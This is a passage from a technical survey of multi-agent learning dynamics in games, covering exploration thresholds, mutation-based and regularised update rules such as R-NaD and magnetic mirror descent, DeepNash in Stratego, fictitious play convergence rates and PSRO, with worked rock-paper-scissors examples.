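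With three or more players, zero-sum payoffs do not guarantee recurrence. Suppose we add a third player to Shapley's game who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. The game is then zero-sum, but the first two players learn exactly as before. The recurrence theorem does extend to many players if every pair of them plays its own zero-sum game, as when several chess programs play each other.

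### How much exploration is enough

In zero-sum games, any positive amount of exploration makes Q-learning settle if the steps are small enough. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) shows that in some of these games, only one player needs to explore. But if that player explores too much, the other switches to a single action to exploit the randomness.

The agents settle at a quantal response equilibrium, where each action's probability is proportional to e^(payoff/T). This is the same as the Nash equilibrium in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, but in most games the two differ, and the difference generally grows with T.

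Hussain and colleagues found an exploration rate that is sufficient in any game. Let δ be the most that one opponent can change the reward of any action by switching its own. With N players, Q-learning converges to a single equilibrium if every player's exploration rate satisfies

T > δ(N − 1).

In rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.1, rock's reward falls from 1 to −1.1 when the opponent switches from scissors to paper, so δ is 2.1. The guarantee for two players therefore requires T above 2.1. At that rate, an agent's play is close to random, because it chooses an action only 1.6 times as often as one that earns 1 less. Near the equilibrium, a much lower T is enough, since deviations shrink once T exceeds β/6, or about 0.017.

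Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, have a sharper condition for games in which every player meets its neighbours in a network, plays the same policy against all of them and adds up the payoffs. If all pairs play the same game, it is enough that

T > δ_I ρ.

δ_I measures how far each pair's payoffs are from zero-sum, and ρ measures how densely the network connects the players. In zero-sum games δ_I is zero, so any positive T works in any network. For rock-paper-scissors, δ_I is twice the absolute value of β. The table gives the exploration rate that each condition requires when β is 0.1.

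| Players | Hussain and colleagues | Leonte and colleagues, all play all | Leonte and colleagues, players in a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2.1 | 0.2 | – |
| **10** | 18.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| **200** | 418 | 39.8 | 0.4 |

In experiments by Leonte and colleagues, as many as 200 agents converged in sparse networks. Play is much harder to stabilise when interaction is dense. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) gave players many possible actions and random payoffs that depended on everyone's choices. As the number of players grew, the range of learning parameters for which play settled shrank to nothing.

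In these results, N is the number of players whose choices affect one another's payoffs, not the number of agents in a league. An agent that plays one opponent at a time and learns from its average result does not need to explore more as the league grows. If payoffs are averaged over opponents, both conditions stay at their two-player values even when every agent plays every other agent.

Leonte and colleagues cite a theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell that limits how far a better learning rule could remove the need for such heavy exploration. If each player's rule ignores the other players' payoffs, it can't lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game. The theorem still applies when mutation is added to such a rule. Convergence to a quantal response equilibrium doesn't contradict the theorem, because at high exploration rates that equilibrium may be far from any Nash equilibrium.

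### Strategies that mutation rarely reaches

In a game with three actions, uniform mutation supplies every action directly. A game-playing network has far more possible policies, even in a game as simple as repeated rock-paper-scissors, where the number of deterministic strategies grows quickly with what a player can remember. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this game to test learning agents.

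| What the player responds to | Deterministic strategies |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 3 |
| **The opponent's last move** | 81 |
| **Both players' last moves** | 59,049 |
| **Both players' last two moves** | More than 10³⁸ |

If a total mutation rate of 1% were spread evenly over 59,049 strategies, each would get a rate of less than 2 in 10 million. With 10³⁸ strategies, no real population could contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

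Exploration usually randomizes single moves, so every strategy is possible but not equally likely. Suppose an agent chooses among ten moves and picks one at random 1% of the time. A move it would otherwise never play then has a probability of 0.1%. If a counter-strategy requires five such moves in a row, the probability of playing all five is 10⁻¹⁵. The first four moves may also lose without the fifth, in which case learning suppresses them before the agent tries the full sequence.

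A pull towards a reference policy has the same limitation. Abe and colleagues require the reference to give every action a positive probability. They guarantee convergence at a speed proportional to the smallest ratio of an action's probability in the reference to its probability at the resting point. If the reference plays an action 0.1% of the time and the resting point plays it a third of the time, the guaranteed speed is 0.3% of what it would be if the two policies matched.

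The number of strategies also affects how much an agent has to learn. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method whose current policy approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. With T now standing for the number of rounds, the remaining error is proportional to (ln d)/T if each player sees what all d of its strategies would have earned. Reaching the same error with 10³⁸ strategies would take only about 80 times as many rounds as with three. If players see only the result of the strategy they chose, the error is roughly proportional to (d/T)^(1/5), so the number of rounds has to grow in proportion to d.

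The method also relies on payoffs being linear in the strategies, meaning that a half-and-half mix of two strategies has the average of their payoffs. This holds for action probabilities in rock-paper-scissors, but not for neural network weights. Random changes to the weights may therefore leave an agent's play unchanged or ruin it, which makes them a poor substitute for mutation between strategies.

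Agents may still need only a few of these strategies. In Hernandez and colleagues' repeated rock-paper-scissors game, ordinary training produced the three players needed for an equilibrium, without random mutation among all possible policies. But in a game like Go, a counter-strategy may depend on a long series of precise moves, which neither training nor random exploration reliably finds.

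## Mutation written into the learning rule

An engineer can build mutation into a learning rule instead of relying on exploration for it. In 2022, Abe and colleagues did this with mutant follow-the-regularised-leader, which turns a rule that cycles in zero-sum games into one that settles near an equilibrium. DeepNash, the program that mastered the board game Stratego that year, similarly pulls its policy towards a reference policy. Later methods differ mainly in the form of this pull and in whether the reference policy changes.

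### The update step by step

Like the ordinary rule with the entropy penalty, the mutant version keeps a total yᵢ for each action and plays it with a probability xᵢ proportional to e^yᵢ. It differs only in what each update adds to the totals:

yᵢ ← yᵢ + η [fᵢ + M (cᵢ − xᵢ) / xᵢ].

Here η is the step size, fᵢ is the action's expected payoff, cᵢ is its probability in the reference policy, and M is the total strength of the pull. Abe and colleagues write M as μ, but with three actions and a uniform reference policy, M is three times the mutation rate μ of the earlier sections.

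The term with M is a bonus for actions that the agent plays less often than the reference does, and a penalty for those it plays more often. Dividing by xᵢ makes the bonus very large for rare actions. With M = 0.01, a rock-paper-scissors action with a probability of 0.1% gets a bonus of 3.3, which exceeds any payoff in the game.

The table shows one update for an agent that plays a copy of itself in the zero-sum game, with η = 0.1, a uniform reference and M = 0.03 (μ = 0.01).

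| | Probability | Payoff | Bonus | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0.600 | 0 | −0.013 | 0.599 |
| **Paper** | 0.200 | +0.400 | +0.020 | 0.209 |
| **Scissors** | 0.200 | −0.400 | +0.020 | 0.192 |

Multiplying each bonus by its action's probability gives −0.008, 0.004 and 0.004, the same changes that mutation caused in a population with the same shares and mutation rate.

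The match is exact in continuous time. An action's probability grows in proportion to how far its payoff plus bonus exceeds the policy's average. The bonuses average zero, because xᵢ times the bonus is M(cᵢ − xᵢ), and both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The average therefore stays at φ, and

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − φ) + M (cᵢ − xᵢ).

This is the replicator-mutator equation, with mutation towards the reference policy.

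### Why the policies settle

Let xᵢ* be the probability of action i at a resting point of this equation. The proof measures the distance from the current policies to that point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all actions of both players:

D = Σ xᵢ* ln(xᵢ*/xᵢ).

D is zero if the policies are at the resting point and positive otherwise. If rᵢ stands for the ratio xᵢ/xᵢ*, then in any two-player zero-sum game

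dD/dt = −M Σ cᵢ (rᵢ + 1/rᵢ − 2).

The bracket is zero when rᵢ is 1 and positive for every other ratio. It is 0.5 for an action played at half or twice its resting probability, and 8.1 for one played at a tenth of it. So D falls from every starting point until both policies reach the resting point. This holds for any resting point, so there can be only one for a given M and reference.

Payoffs don't appear in the formula because one player's gain is the other's loss. Without mutation, the two players' payoff terms cancel and D stays constant, which is why play cycles. With mutation, the actions' payoffs differ slightly at the resting point, and these differences exactly balance mutation's pull there. In other games the payoff terms may not cancel, so mutation may have to exceed a threshold to stop the cycling.

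### Less bias or faster convergence

The resting point is usually not a Nash equilibrium, because the reference pulls the policies away from it. Abe and colleagues' bound on exploitability has one part for this bias and another for the distance still to go:

exploitability after time t ≤ 2M + C e^(−Mξt/2).

C depends on the largest payoff in the game and on the initial distance D, and ξ is the smallest ratio cᵢ/xᵢ* of any action. D shrinks at a rate of at least Mξ. The exponent in the exploitability bound contains half that rate because the bound uses the square root of D.

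The 2022 simulations included a biased rock-paper-scissors game in which beating scissors with rock is worth 0.3 and the other two wins are worth 0.1 each. The equilibrium is 20% rock, 60% paper and 20% scissors. The table shows where the mutant rule settles with a uniform reference.

| Pull M | Resting policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability there | Bound on it, 2M | Time for the exponential term to fall to 1% |
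|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 22.5%, 59.3%, 18.2% | 0.0088 | 0.02 | 1,640 |
| **0.001** | 20.2%, 60.0%, 19.8% | 0.0009 | 0.002 | 16,600 |

Making mutation ten times rarer reduces the bias to a tenth, but the guaranteed convergence takes ten times as long. At a step size of 0.1, the values in the last column correspond to 16,400 and 166,000 updates.

### Moving the reference

The algorithm can avoid this trade-off by copying the current policy into the reference at regular intervals. If the policy no longer moves after a copy, it equals its reference, so the pull toward the reference is zero and only payoffs affect the policy. If it still plays every action, all actions must then earn the same payoff, so the policy is a Nash equilibrium.

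In the biased game with M = 0.01, the policy first settles at an exploitability of 0.0088. If that policy is copied into the reference, the next resting point has an exploitability of about 0.0015, and each later copy brings the policy roughly eight times closer to equilibrium. With M = 0.1, the policy settles faster after each copy, but a copy removes only about a fifth of the remaining distance.

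Mutation toward a moving reference copied from the agent's own policy still damps the cycle. Unlike mutation toward a uniform reference, though, it adds very little probability to actions that the agent had nearly abandoned when the copy was made, so it does little to bring back forgotten strategies.

### The 2022 simulations and optimistic updates

Abe and colleagues compared their rule with ordinary follow-the-regularised-leader and with an optimistic version, which converges without mutation. The optimistic version uses twice the current payoff minus the previous one, which is what the next payoff would be if the last change repeated. In a cyclic game, this makes the agent respond to the strategy its opponent is moving towards.

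When the three moves in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors have nearly equal probabilities, optimism turns the outward spiral caused by finite steps into an inward one. With a step size of 0.1, the ordinary rule's swings grow by a factor of e about every 600 updates, and the optimistic rule's swings shrink at the same rate. Mutation at μ = 0.01 took 751 updates to shrink them by the same factor, so the two remedies are about equally fast here, and optimism also leaves no bias.

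In the first set of simulations, each player saw what all of its actions would have earned. The researchers tested the biased rock-paper-scissors game, games with random payoffs and 10 or 50 actions per player, and a game in which one player has a whole line of equilibrium strategies. They averaged results over 100 runs per game, with η = 0.1 and M = 0.01. In the biased game, the ordinary rule cycled, the optimistic rule approached equilibrium gradually, and the mutant rule settled quickly near it. Across the games, the mutant rule's exploitability levelled off above zero with a fixed reference, but fell quickly towards zero when the algorithm copied the current strategy into the reference every 4,000 updates, or every 20,000 in the random games.

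In the game with many equilibria, the mutant rule always settled at the same point, while the optimistic rule ended at a different equilibrium from each starting point. This matches Bomze and Burger's finding that mutation breaks a continuum of resting points into isolated ones.

In the second set, each player saw only the payoff of the action it had played, a condition known as bandit feedback, so the algorithm had to work with noisy payoff estimates. Neither the ordinary nor the optimistic rule converged. The mutant rule, with a fixed reference and a step size of 0.0001, still settled near its resting point. Abe and colleagues had proved convergence only for continuous time and full information, so the evidence for bandit feedback was purely experimental.

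Optimism probably failed because it extrapolates from the last change in payoffs, much of which is noise when feedback is so limited. The mutation bonus has no such noise, since an agent knows both its own policy and the reference policy.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule with a different kind of pull, called magnetic mirror descent. Its reference policy, the magnet, is normally fixed. If T is the strength of the pull, the new probability of action i is proportional to

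[xᵢ · cᵢ^(ηT) · e^(ηfᵢ)]^(1/(1+ηT)).

For small steps, this amounts to adding a bonus of T ln(cᵢ/xᵢ) to each payoff. If the magnet is uniform, the result is the equation for Q-learning with exploration rate T, and play settles at the same quantal response equilibrium.

This logarithmic pull, like exploration in Q-learning, differs from mutation mainly in how it treats rare actions. The table gives the bonus per unit of strength in a game with three actions and a uniform reference.

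| Probability of the action | Mutation | Logarithmic pull |
|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | −0.44 | −0.59 |
| **0.1** | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| **0.01** | 32 | 3.5 |
| **0.001** | 332 | 5.8 |

Sokota and colleagues proved that magnetic mirror descent converges exponentially fast to its resting point in two-player zero-sum games. For a game with a single decision, the step size η can be at most T, the strength of the pull, divided by the square of the largest payoff. Each update then divides the distance to the resting point by at least 1 + ηT. In rock-paper-scissors, T = 0.1 allows a step size of 0.1, and the distance halves within 70 updates. With T = 0.01, the largest allowed step is also ten times smaller, so the distance is guaranteed to halve only within about 6,900 updates, roughly a hundred times as many.

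The bias remains as long as the magnet and T stay fixed. In four small games, including two versions of poker, Sokota and colleagues removed it by weakening the pull over time or by letting the magnet trail behind the policy. Both variants approached the Nash equilibrium, but they gave no proof for either. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses the method with a fixed magnet, reports that there are still no known convergence results for a switched magnet or a weakening pull.

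They also trained neural networks on two small board games with hidden moves, 3×3 Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, and used freshly trained opponents to estimate exploitability. Between 1 million and 10 million training steps, magnetic mirror descent reliably became harder to exploit, while PPO, a common policy-gradient method, did not. Magnetic mirror descent also beat PPO in direct matches.

### Periodic snapshots and DeepNash

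Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) combines the logarithmic pull with a reference that moves in jumps. It repeats three steps:

1. It changes the rewards. Each player pays T ln(xᵢ/cᵢ) for playing action i and receives whatever the opponent pays by the same rule, so the game remains zero-sum.
2. The players learn by the replicator equation in this modified game until they settle.
3. The policies at which they settled become the new references.

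*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) illustrates a round with matching pennies. Both players' reference policies start at 99.9% heads, and T is 0.2. The player who wants the coins to match settles at 89.6% heads, and the other player at 26.3%. These policies, still far from the even mixture, become the references for the next round. In a game with a single decision and a unique equilibrium, the policies reached in successive rounds converge to that equilibrium.

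Within a round, the distance D shrinks at a rate of at least T. With mutation, the guaranteed rate is Mξ, which is lower if the reference rarely plays an action that the resting point uses often. A stronger pull makes each round faster and more stable, but the players need more rounds because they settle closer to the old reference.

DeepNash applies this procedure to Stratego, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. The game has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states. Perolat and colleagues used Hennes and colleagues' neural version of the replicator equation for the second step. They ran each round for a fixed number of updates and then moved gradually to the next reference.

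In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon platform and won 42, which placed it third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs, none of which it had trained against. These were the first expert-level results for an AI system in Stratego.

The matches tested the whole system, so they do not show how much the moving reference contributed. Perolat and colleagues also could not calculate exploitability, because finding best responses in Stratego is intractable. Because its policy gave every move some probability, DeepNash occasionally made obvious mistakes. To correct this, they had to remove the least likely moves through additional training and filters during play, which is the opposite of what mutation does.

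### Running averages and stale references

GARIP, which Savcı proposed in 2026, uses the running average of the agent's past policies as the reference. In games with a payoff table, each update takes an optimistic step and then replaces a fixed fraction of the policy, 2% by default, with that average. This replacement is literally mutation, except that the mutants follow the average past policy. With neural networks, GARIP uses the logarithmic pull instead.

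| Method | Reference | Pull | Relation to mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutant rule, fixed reference** | Fixed | Mutation | Identical in continuous time |
| **Mutant rule, copied reference** | Snapshot | Mutation | Identical between copies |
| **Magnetic mirror descent** | Usually fixed | Logarithmic | Similar near the reference only |
| **R-NaD** | Snapshot | Logarithmic | Similar near the reference only |
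| **GARIP, payoff tables** | Running average | Mixing of probabilities | Mutation with a moving target, plus optimism |
| **GARIP, neural networks** | Running average | Logarithmic | Similar near the reference only |

Savcı describes R-NaD and magnetic mirror descent as GARIP with a different reference. The references do differ, but this description leaves out the form of the pull, which matters for rare actions.

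A moving reference that lags too far behind pulls the agent back to an outdated policy that opponents can exploit. If the algorithm replaces a snapshot every 200 updates, the snapshot's age rises from 0 to about 200 updates and averages about 100. A running average that moves 1% of the way to the current network at each update has a constant lag of about 100 updates, half the snapshot's peak.

Savcı tested both in the Coin Game, a simple two-player game, with 10 random seeds at each of four pull strengths. A run counted as collapsed if a freshly trained opponent could make a profit against the final policy. When both methods had a mean lag of 100, 10 of the 40 snapshot runs collapsed and none of the 40 running-average runs did. Most of this difference disappeared when the peak lags were equal instead.

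| Peak lag in updates | Collapsed with a snapshot | Collapsed with a running average |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 0% | 0% |
| **200** | 25% | 25% |
| **400** | 47% | 50% |
| **800** | 55% | 75% |

An engineer can therefore make snapshots equally safe by taking them more often. Across all the settings Savcı tried, the collapse rates were 25% for GARIP and 32% for R-NaD, a difference that could be due to chance. The tests kept the snapshot schedule and the pull strength constant, so they don't cover DeepNash's gradual transitions between references.

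At each method's best settings, GARIP and R-NaD performed equally well. In the Coin Game, freshly trained opponents lost an average of 11.3 points against GARIP and 11.1 against R-NaD. They lost 1.7 against naive self-play and won 7.8 against magnetic mirror descent. The next table shows how often such opponents won in four board games, averaged over eight seeds, so lower numbers are better for the agent.

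| | GARIP | R-NaD | Magnetic mirror descent | Naive self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Connect Four** | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% |
| **Othello** | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| **Animal Shogi** | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% |
| **Hex** | 92% | 89% | 96% | 93% |

In Connect Four and Othello, a moving reference helped greatly, while a fixed one hardly helped. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, the agent trained by naive self-play became steadily harder to exploit, so there was no cycle to damp, and every kind of pull made the agent weaker. Hex was too difficult for all four methods.

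In games with payoff tables, a strong pull can also make GARIP's policy and its average agree before either reaches equilibrium, and exploitability then stays near 0.1. Savcı calls this premature consensus. With up to four actions, it did not occur even when each update replaced 40% of the policy. The largest share that avoided it was 10% with 8 actions and 2%, the default, with 12. Optimism without any pull reached equilibrium in the same games. Savcı proved that GARIP converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium that uses every action. Convergence from any starting point remains a conjecture, which covers only weak pulls.

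Tuning is a problem for all of these methods. In *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that manually chosen references and fixed pull strengths often lead to slow convergence, oscillation or stagnation. In their experiments, an algorithm that adjusts both during training converged faster than existing methods.

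### Pulling only one player

The asymmetric method that Abe and colleagues published in 2026 removes the bias without moving the reference. It pulls only one player toward the reference, here through a penalty that grows with the squared distance from the uniform policy. If the pull is weak enough, that player settles exactly at an equilibrium strategy.

The reason is easiest to see when both players use all their actions. The policy of the player without a pull can stay constant only if all that player's actions earn the same payoff, which happens only when the other player uses an equilibrium strategy. The pull on one player therefore shifts the other player's policy.

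Their example is the biased rock-paper-scissors game from 2022 with payoffs ten times as large. At a pull of 1.5, the player subject to it settles at the equilibrium of 20% rock, 60% paper and 20% scissors, while the opponent settles at 32%, 60% and 8%. The opponent's share of scissors falls as the pull gets stronger and reaches zero at a pull of 2.5. Beyond that point, the first player no longer settles exactly at the equilibrium.

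Finding equilibrium strategies for both players requires running the algorithm twice, with the roles exchanged. The largest safe pull also depends on the game and can be arbitrarily small, so a variant of the algorithm halves the pull until exploitability is low enough. Each extra digit of accuracy takes about the same number of updates, but that number may be very large in some games.

### What learning from played games costs

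*On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Masaka, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of pull when an agent has to estimate payoffs from the games it plays, as it must in a large game. It shows that both come from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between policy and reference, with the reference first in the formula for mutation and the policy first for R-NaD's pull.

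The order affects how much noise the pull adds. In a game with several moves, the value of a move includes the bonuses the agent expects to collect later. Mutation bonuses average zero at every decision, so the agent doesn't need to estimate the later ones. Logarithmic bonuses don't average zero, so the agent must estimate their future sum from sampled games, which adds noise.

Masaka and colleagues tested both pulls in small versions of poker, Liar's Dice and the bidding game Goofspiel, with references that the algorithm updated periodically. Both pulls made the final policy much less exploitable than the ordinary rule did. The logarithmic pull was slightly better in most games, but mutation was clearly better in Leduc poker.

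A further test on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, used fixed references and matched the biases of the two pulls. Mutation at a strength of 0.05 had the same bias as the logarithmic pull at about 0.01. When the agents learned from sampled games, the two performed equally well at these strengths. At four times the mutation strength, with biases again matched, mutation ended with much lower exploitability than the logarithmic pull. Mutation's lower noise therefore seems to matter mainly when the pull is strong.

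Even the best rule converges slowly if each player learns only from the results of its own actions. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Harder Path* that, in this setting, the exploitability of the current policies can't be guaranteed to fall faster than T^(−1/4), where T is now the number of games played. For the average of all policies, T^(−1/2) is possible. Ignoring constants, reaching an exploitability of 0.01 takes 10,000 games for the average and 100 million for the current policies. Earlier methods with a guarantee of T^(−1/8) would need 10¹⁶.

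The proof uses a game with two actions per player, in which one player doesn't know a small difference ε in the payoffs. If the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy, both actions win equally often whatever ε is, so the results don't help the player estimate ε. If the opponent deviates by δ, the player needs about 1/(δε)² games to detect ε. An algorithm that only has to output a good average can keep δ large during training. If the policies themselves have to converge, both errors must shrink together, and reducing them to 0.01 takes about 1/0.01⁴, or 100 million, games.

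Fiegel and colleagues matched this limit, up to logarithmic factors, with a rule that pulls both players towards the uniform policy. The pull introduces a bias proportional to its strength, and the remaining error after T games is proportional to 1/(strength × √T). The two balance when the strength is about T^(−1/4), or 0.01 for 100 million games, so the engineer must fix the length of training in advance. Fiegel and colleagues could not prove that the method converges if the pull weakens during training.

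The limit doesn't apply if the players can see each other's moves, because they can then estimate the payoff table directly and reach T^(−1/2). Self-play software controls both sides and can record every move, so it could do this in a small game, but Stratego has too many strategies for any program to fill in a table of every pair.

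## Training against past opponents

Mutation and reference policies change how an agent updates its own strategy, while memory changes which opponents it faces. An agent with memory trains against old strategies as well as the current one, so it can't do well just by beating the latest. Mutation damps the swings of the current strategy, but memory in its simplest form leaves that strategy cycling forever, and only the average of all the strategies played approaches equilibrium. Memory also can't add a strategy that training has never produced.

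### Fictitious play by hand

Suppose two players use fictitious play in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors. To choose the next move, each player adds up what rock, paper and scissors would have earned against all the opponent's moves so far, and picks the move with the highest total. Both players begin with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, so their moves always match.

| Round | Both play | Rock, paper, scissors played so far | Totals for rock, paper, scissors |
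|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| **2** | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| **3** | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 |
| **4** | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 |
| **5** | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 |
| **6** | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 |
| **7** | Scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 |
| **8** | Scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 |
| **9** | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 |
| **10** | Rock | 2, 3, 5 | 2, −3, 1 |
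| **11** | Rock | 3, 3, 5 | 2, −2, 0 |
| **12** | Rock | 4, 3, 5 | 2, −1, −1 |

Rock continues through round 16, and then paper takes over for nine rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) describes runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on, so the nth run ends in round n². The next table shows later rounds of the same game.

| After round | Share of rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability of the average | Length of the latest run |
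|---|---|---|---|
| **9** | 11%, 33%, 56% | 0.44 | 5 |
| **100** | 40%, 27%, 33% | 0.14 | 19 |
| **10,000** | 34.0%, 32.7%, 33.3% | 0.013 | 199 |
| **1,000,000** | 33.4%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0.0013 | 1,999 |

A run that starts around round t lasts about 2√t rounds. Runs therefore get longer but make up a shrinking share of the history, so the average settles. The current move never settles, and in round 1,000,000 both players are still playing pure rock, with an exploitability of 2.

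The speed of convergence follows from the totals. A move ties with itself, so the leading total can rise only when the players switch moves. It rises by two thirds per switch on average, and the players switch about √t times in t rounds. Dividing the leading total by t and doubling it to count both players gives an exploitability of about 1.33/√t for the average.

Follow-the-regularised-leader keeps the same totals as fictitious play and differs only in adding a penalty that keeps its choices spread out. The penalty matters less as the step size grows. The replicator equation is a form of follow-the-regularised-leader, so an agent that follows it also responds to the opponent's whole history, even if it only ever plays the latest copy. The agent still cycles, so remembering the past is not enough to make the current policy settle.

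### Shorter memories

A player that responds only to the opponent's latest move cycles through rock, paper and scissors every three rounds. Its average is exactly one third each after every cycle, which is better than the average under fictitious play, but only because every win is worth the same. If rock gains 2 from beating scissors and the game is still zero-sum, the player still plays each move a third of the time, and its average keeps an exploitability of 2/3, like that of the finite population in which winning mutants always take over. The average under fictitious play converges to the equilibrium in this game too.

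Remembering a fixed number of recent moves slows the cycle without shrinking it. Suppose each player responds to the last four moves. After the opening rock, both play three rounds of paper, three of scissors, three of rock, and so on. In general, the players switch when more than two thirds of the remembered moves are the same. With a memory of 100 moves, each run lasts 67 rounds and a full cycle takes 201. At this memory length or longer, the exploitability of the mixture of remembered moves varies between roughly 2/3 and 4/3.

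Letting the memory grow does not stop the cycling if the memory always drops the older half of the history. Each run lasts about one and a half times as long as the one before, and even the average over all rounds keeps moving. Hernandez and colleagues used this window in some of their experiments, and the agents lost to earlier versions of themselves that had just dropped out of it.

### How fast the average converges

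Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages under fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, but the rate her proof guarantees is very slow. If one player has m actions and the other has n, exploitability after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With three actions each, the bound shrinks as t^(−1/4). Ignoring the constant, it would take 100 million rounds to guarantee an exploitability of 0.01, which rock-paper-scissors reaches after about 18,000.

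Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that play converges at speed t^(−1/2) in all such games. Daskalakis and Pan (2014) refuted this in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* for the case where ties may be broken in the least helpful way each time. In their counterexample, a simple matching game with n actions, the speed drops to t^(−1/n). With a fixed tie-breaking rule, the same game converges at Karlin's speed, so it remained unclear whether tie-breaking alone caused the slowdown.

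Wang settled that question with a ten-action game in which no ties occur after the first move, yet exploitability falls only as t^(−1/3). The game contains three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and play moves from one copy to the next. The payoffs between copies cancel most of the progress made within each one, so play starts almost from scratch each time it enters a copy.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended the idea to a family of games. Each game contains the previous one, plus extra actions that restore the totals to nearly the same relative positions after a long stretch of play. The players then have to work through the smaller game again. A computer-checked proof shows that, for any whole number k from 2 upwards, exploitability falls as t^(−1/k) in a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions.

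| Speed | Actions per player | Rounds to reach 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| **t^(−1/2)** | 4 | 10,000 |
| **t^(−1/3)** | 11 | 1 million |
| **t^(−1/4)** | 20 | 100 million |
| **t^(−1/8)** | 76 | 10¹⁶ |

These games are artificial, and nobody knows which features of a game guarantee convergence at the speed Karlin conjectured. Cyclic games seem to be among the easier ones. In *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) proved that play converges at this speed in rings of any length where each strategy beats one neighbour and loses to the other. The proof assumes that both players start with the same strategy, but the stakes can differ from pair to pair, and players can use any rule to choose between equally good strategies.

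Convergence is slow partly because the players update in discrete rounds. If they adjusted continuously, the error would fall as 1/t in every two-player zero-sum game, a 1998 result that *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts. Outside zero-sum games, even the players' average strategies may never converge, as in Shapley's game.

### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past move the same weight. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, set the weights by solving a game among the stored policies. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, built the method around a loop:

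1. Start with a population of one policy, which plays at random.
2. Let the stored policies play each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to compute a mixture of the stored policies, such as their Nash mixture.
4. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from this mixture, add it to the population and go back to step 2.

The opponents in step 4 are frozen, so any single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm can train the new policy. Other choices of weights in step 3 reproduce older methods. Putting all the weight on the newest policy trains each new policy as a best response to the latest opponent, and equal weights give a form of fictitious play.

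In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO with the Nash mixture needs only three policies. If the first always plays rock, the best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so the Nash mixture of the two is pure paper, and the next policy is scissors. The Nash mixture of all three gives each a third of the weight. No policy can gain against it, so the loop ends at the exact equilibrium. If rock's win over scissors is worth 2 instead of 1, the same three policies are enough for PSRO to find the correct weights of 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors.

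The same reasoning shows why the loop ends in any finite two-player zero-sum game when best responses are exact. In a symmetric game, no stored policy earns more than zero against the Nash mixture of the population. If some policy in the full game does earn more, the best response is one that the population doesn't yet contain. The game has finitely many deterministic policies, so eventually no policy earns more than zero against the mixture, which is then an equilibrium of the full game. The argument puts no useful limit on the number of rounds, which could in principle be as large as the number of policies.

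Reinforcement learning produces only approximate best responses, which weakens the argument. If a new policy fails to beat the mixture, the mixture may be an equilibrium, or training may have got stuck. If the new policy gains at most δ and falls short of the best response by ε, the mixture's exploitability is at most 2(δ + ε), but ε is usually unknown.

*NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) describes two further problems. Developers have to cut training short on a schedule chosen in advance, so half-trained policies accumulate in the population. And if each new policy starts from scratch, it has to relearn the basic skills of the game against ever stronger opponents, which soon becomes infeasible. Liu, Marris and colleagues instead use a single network to represent all the policies, with the opponent mixture as an input. Every policy continues to train, and skills carry over from one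 to another.

Filling in the payoff table also takes computation. A population of 100 policies has 4,950 pairings, and the next policy adds 100 more. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players.

PSRO also doesn't produce a single strong agent in a cyclic game. Liu and colleagues note that once the opponents form an equilibrium mixture in rock-paper-scissors, every reply earns zero, so the final policy can be anything. A developer who wants the equilibrium has to deploy the whole mixture.

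Evolutionary computation had a simpler way to train against past opponents well before PSRO. The hall of fame, which Rosin and Belew described in 1997, keeps the best individual of every generation. New individuals compete against a sample of these champions as well as against their contemporaries. Unlike PSRO, the method doesn't require solving a game to decide how much weight each opponent gets.

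### How many opponents a game requires

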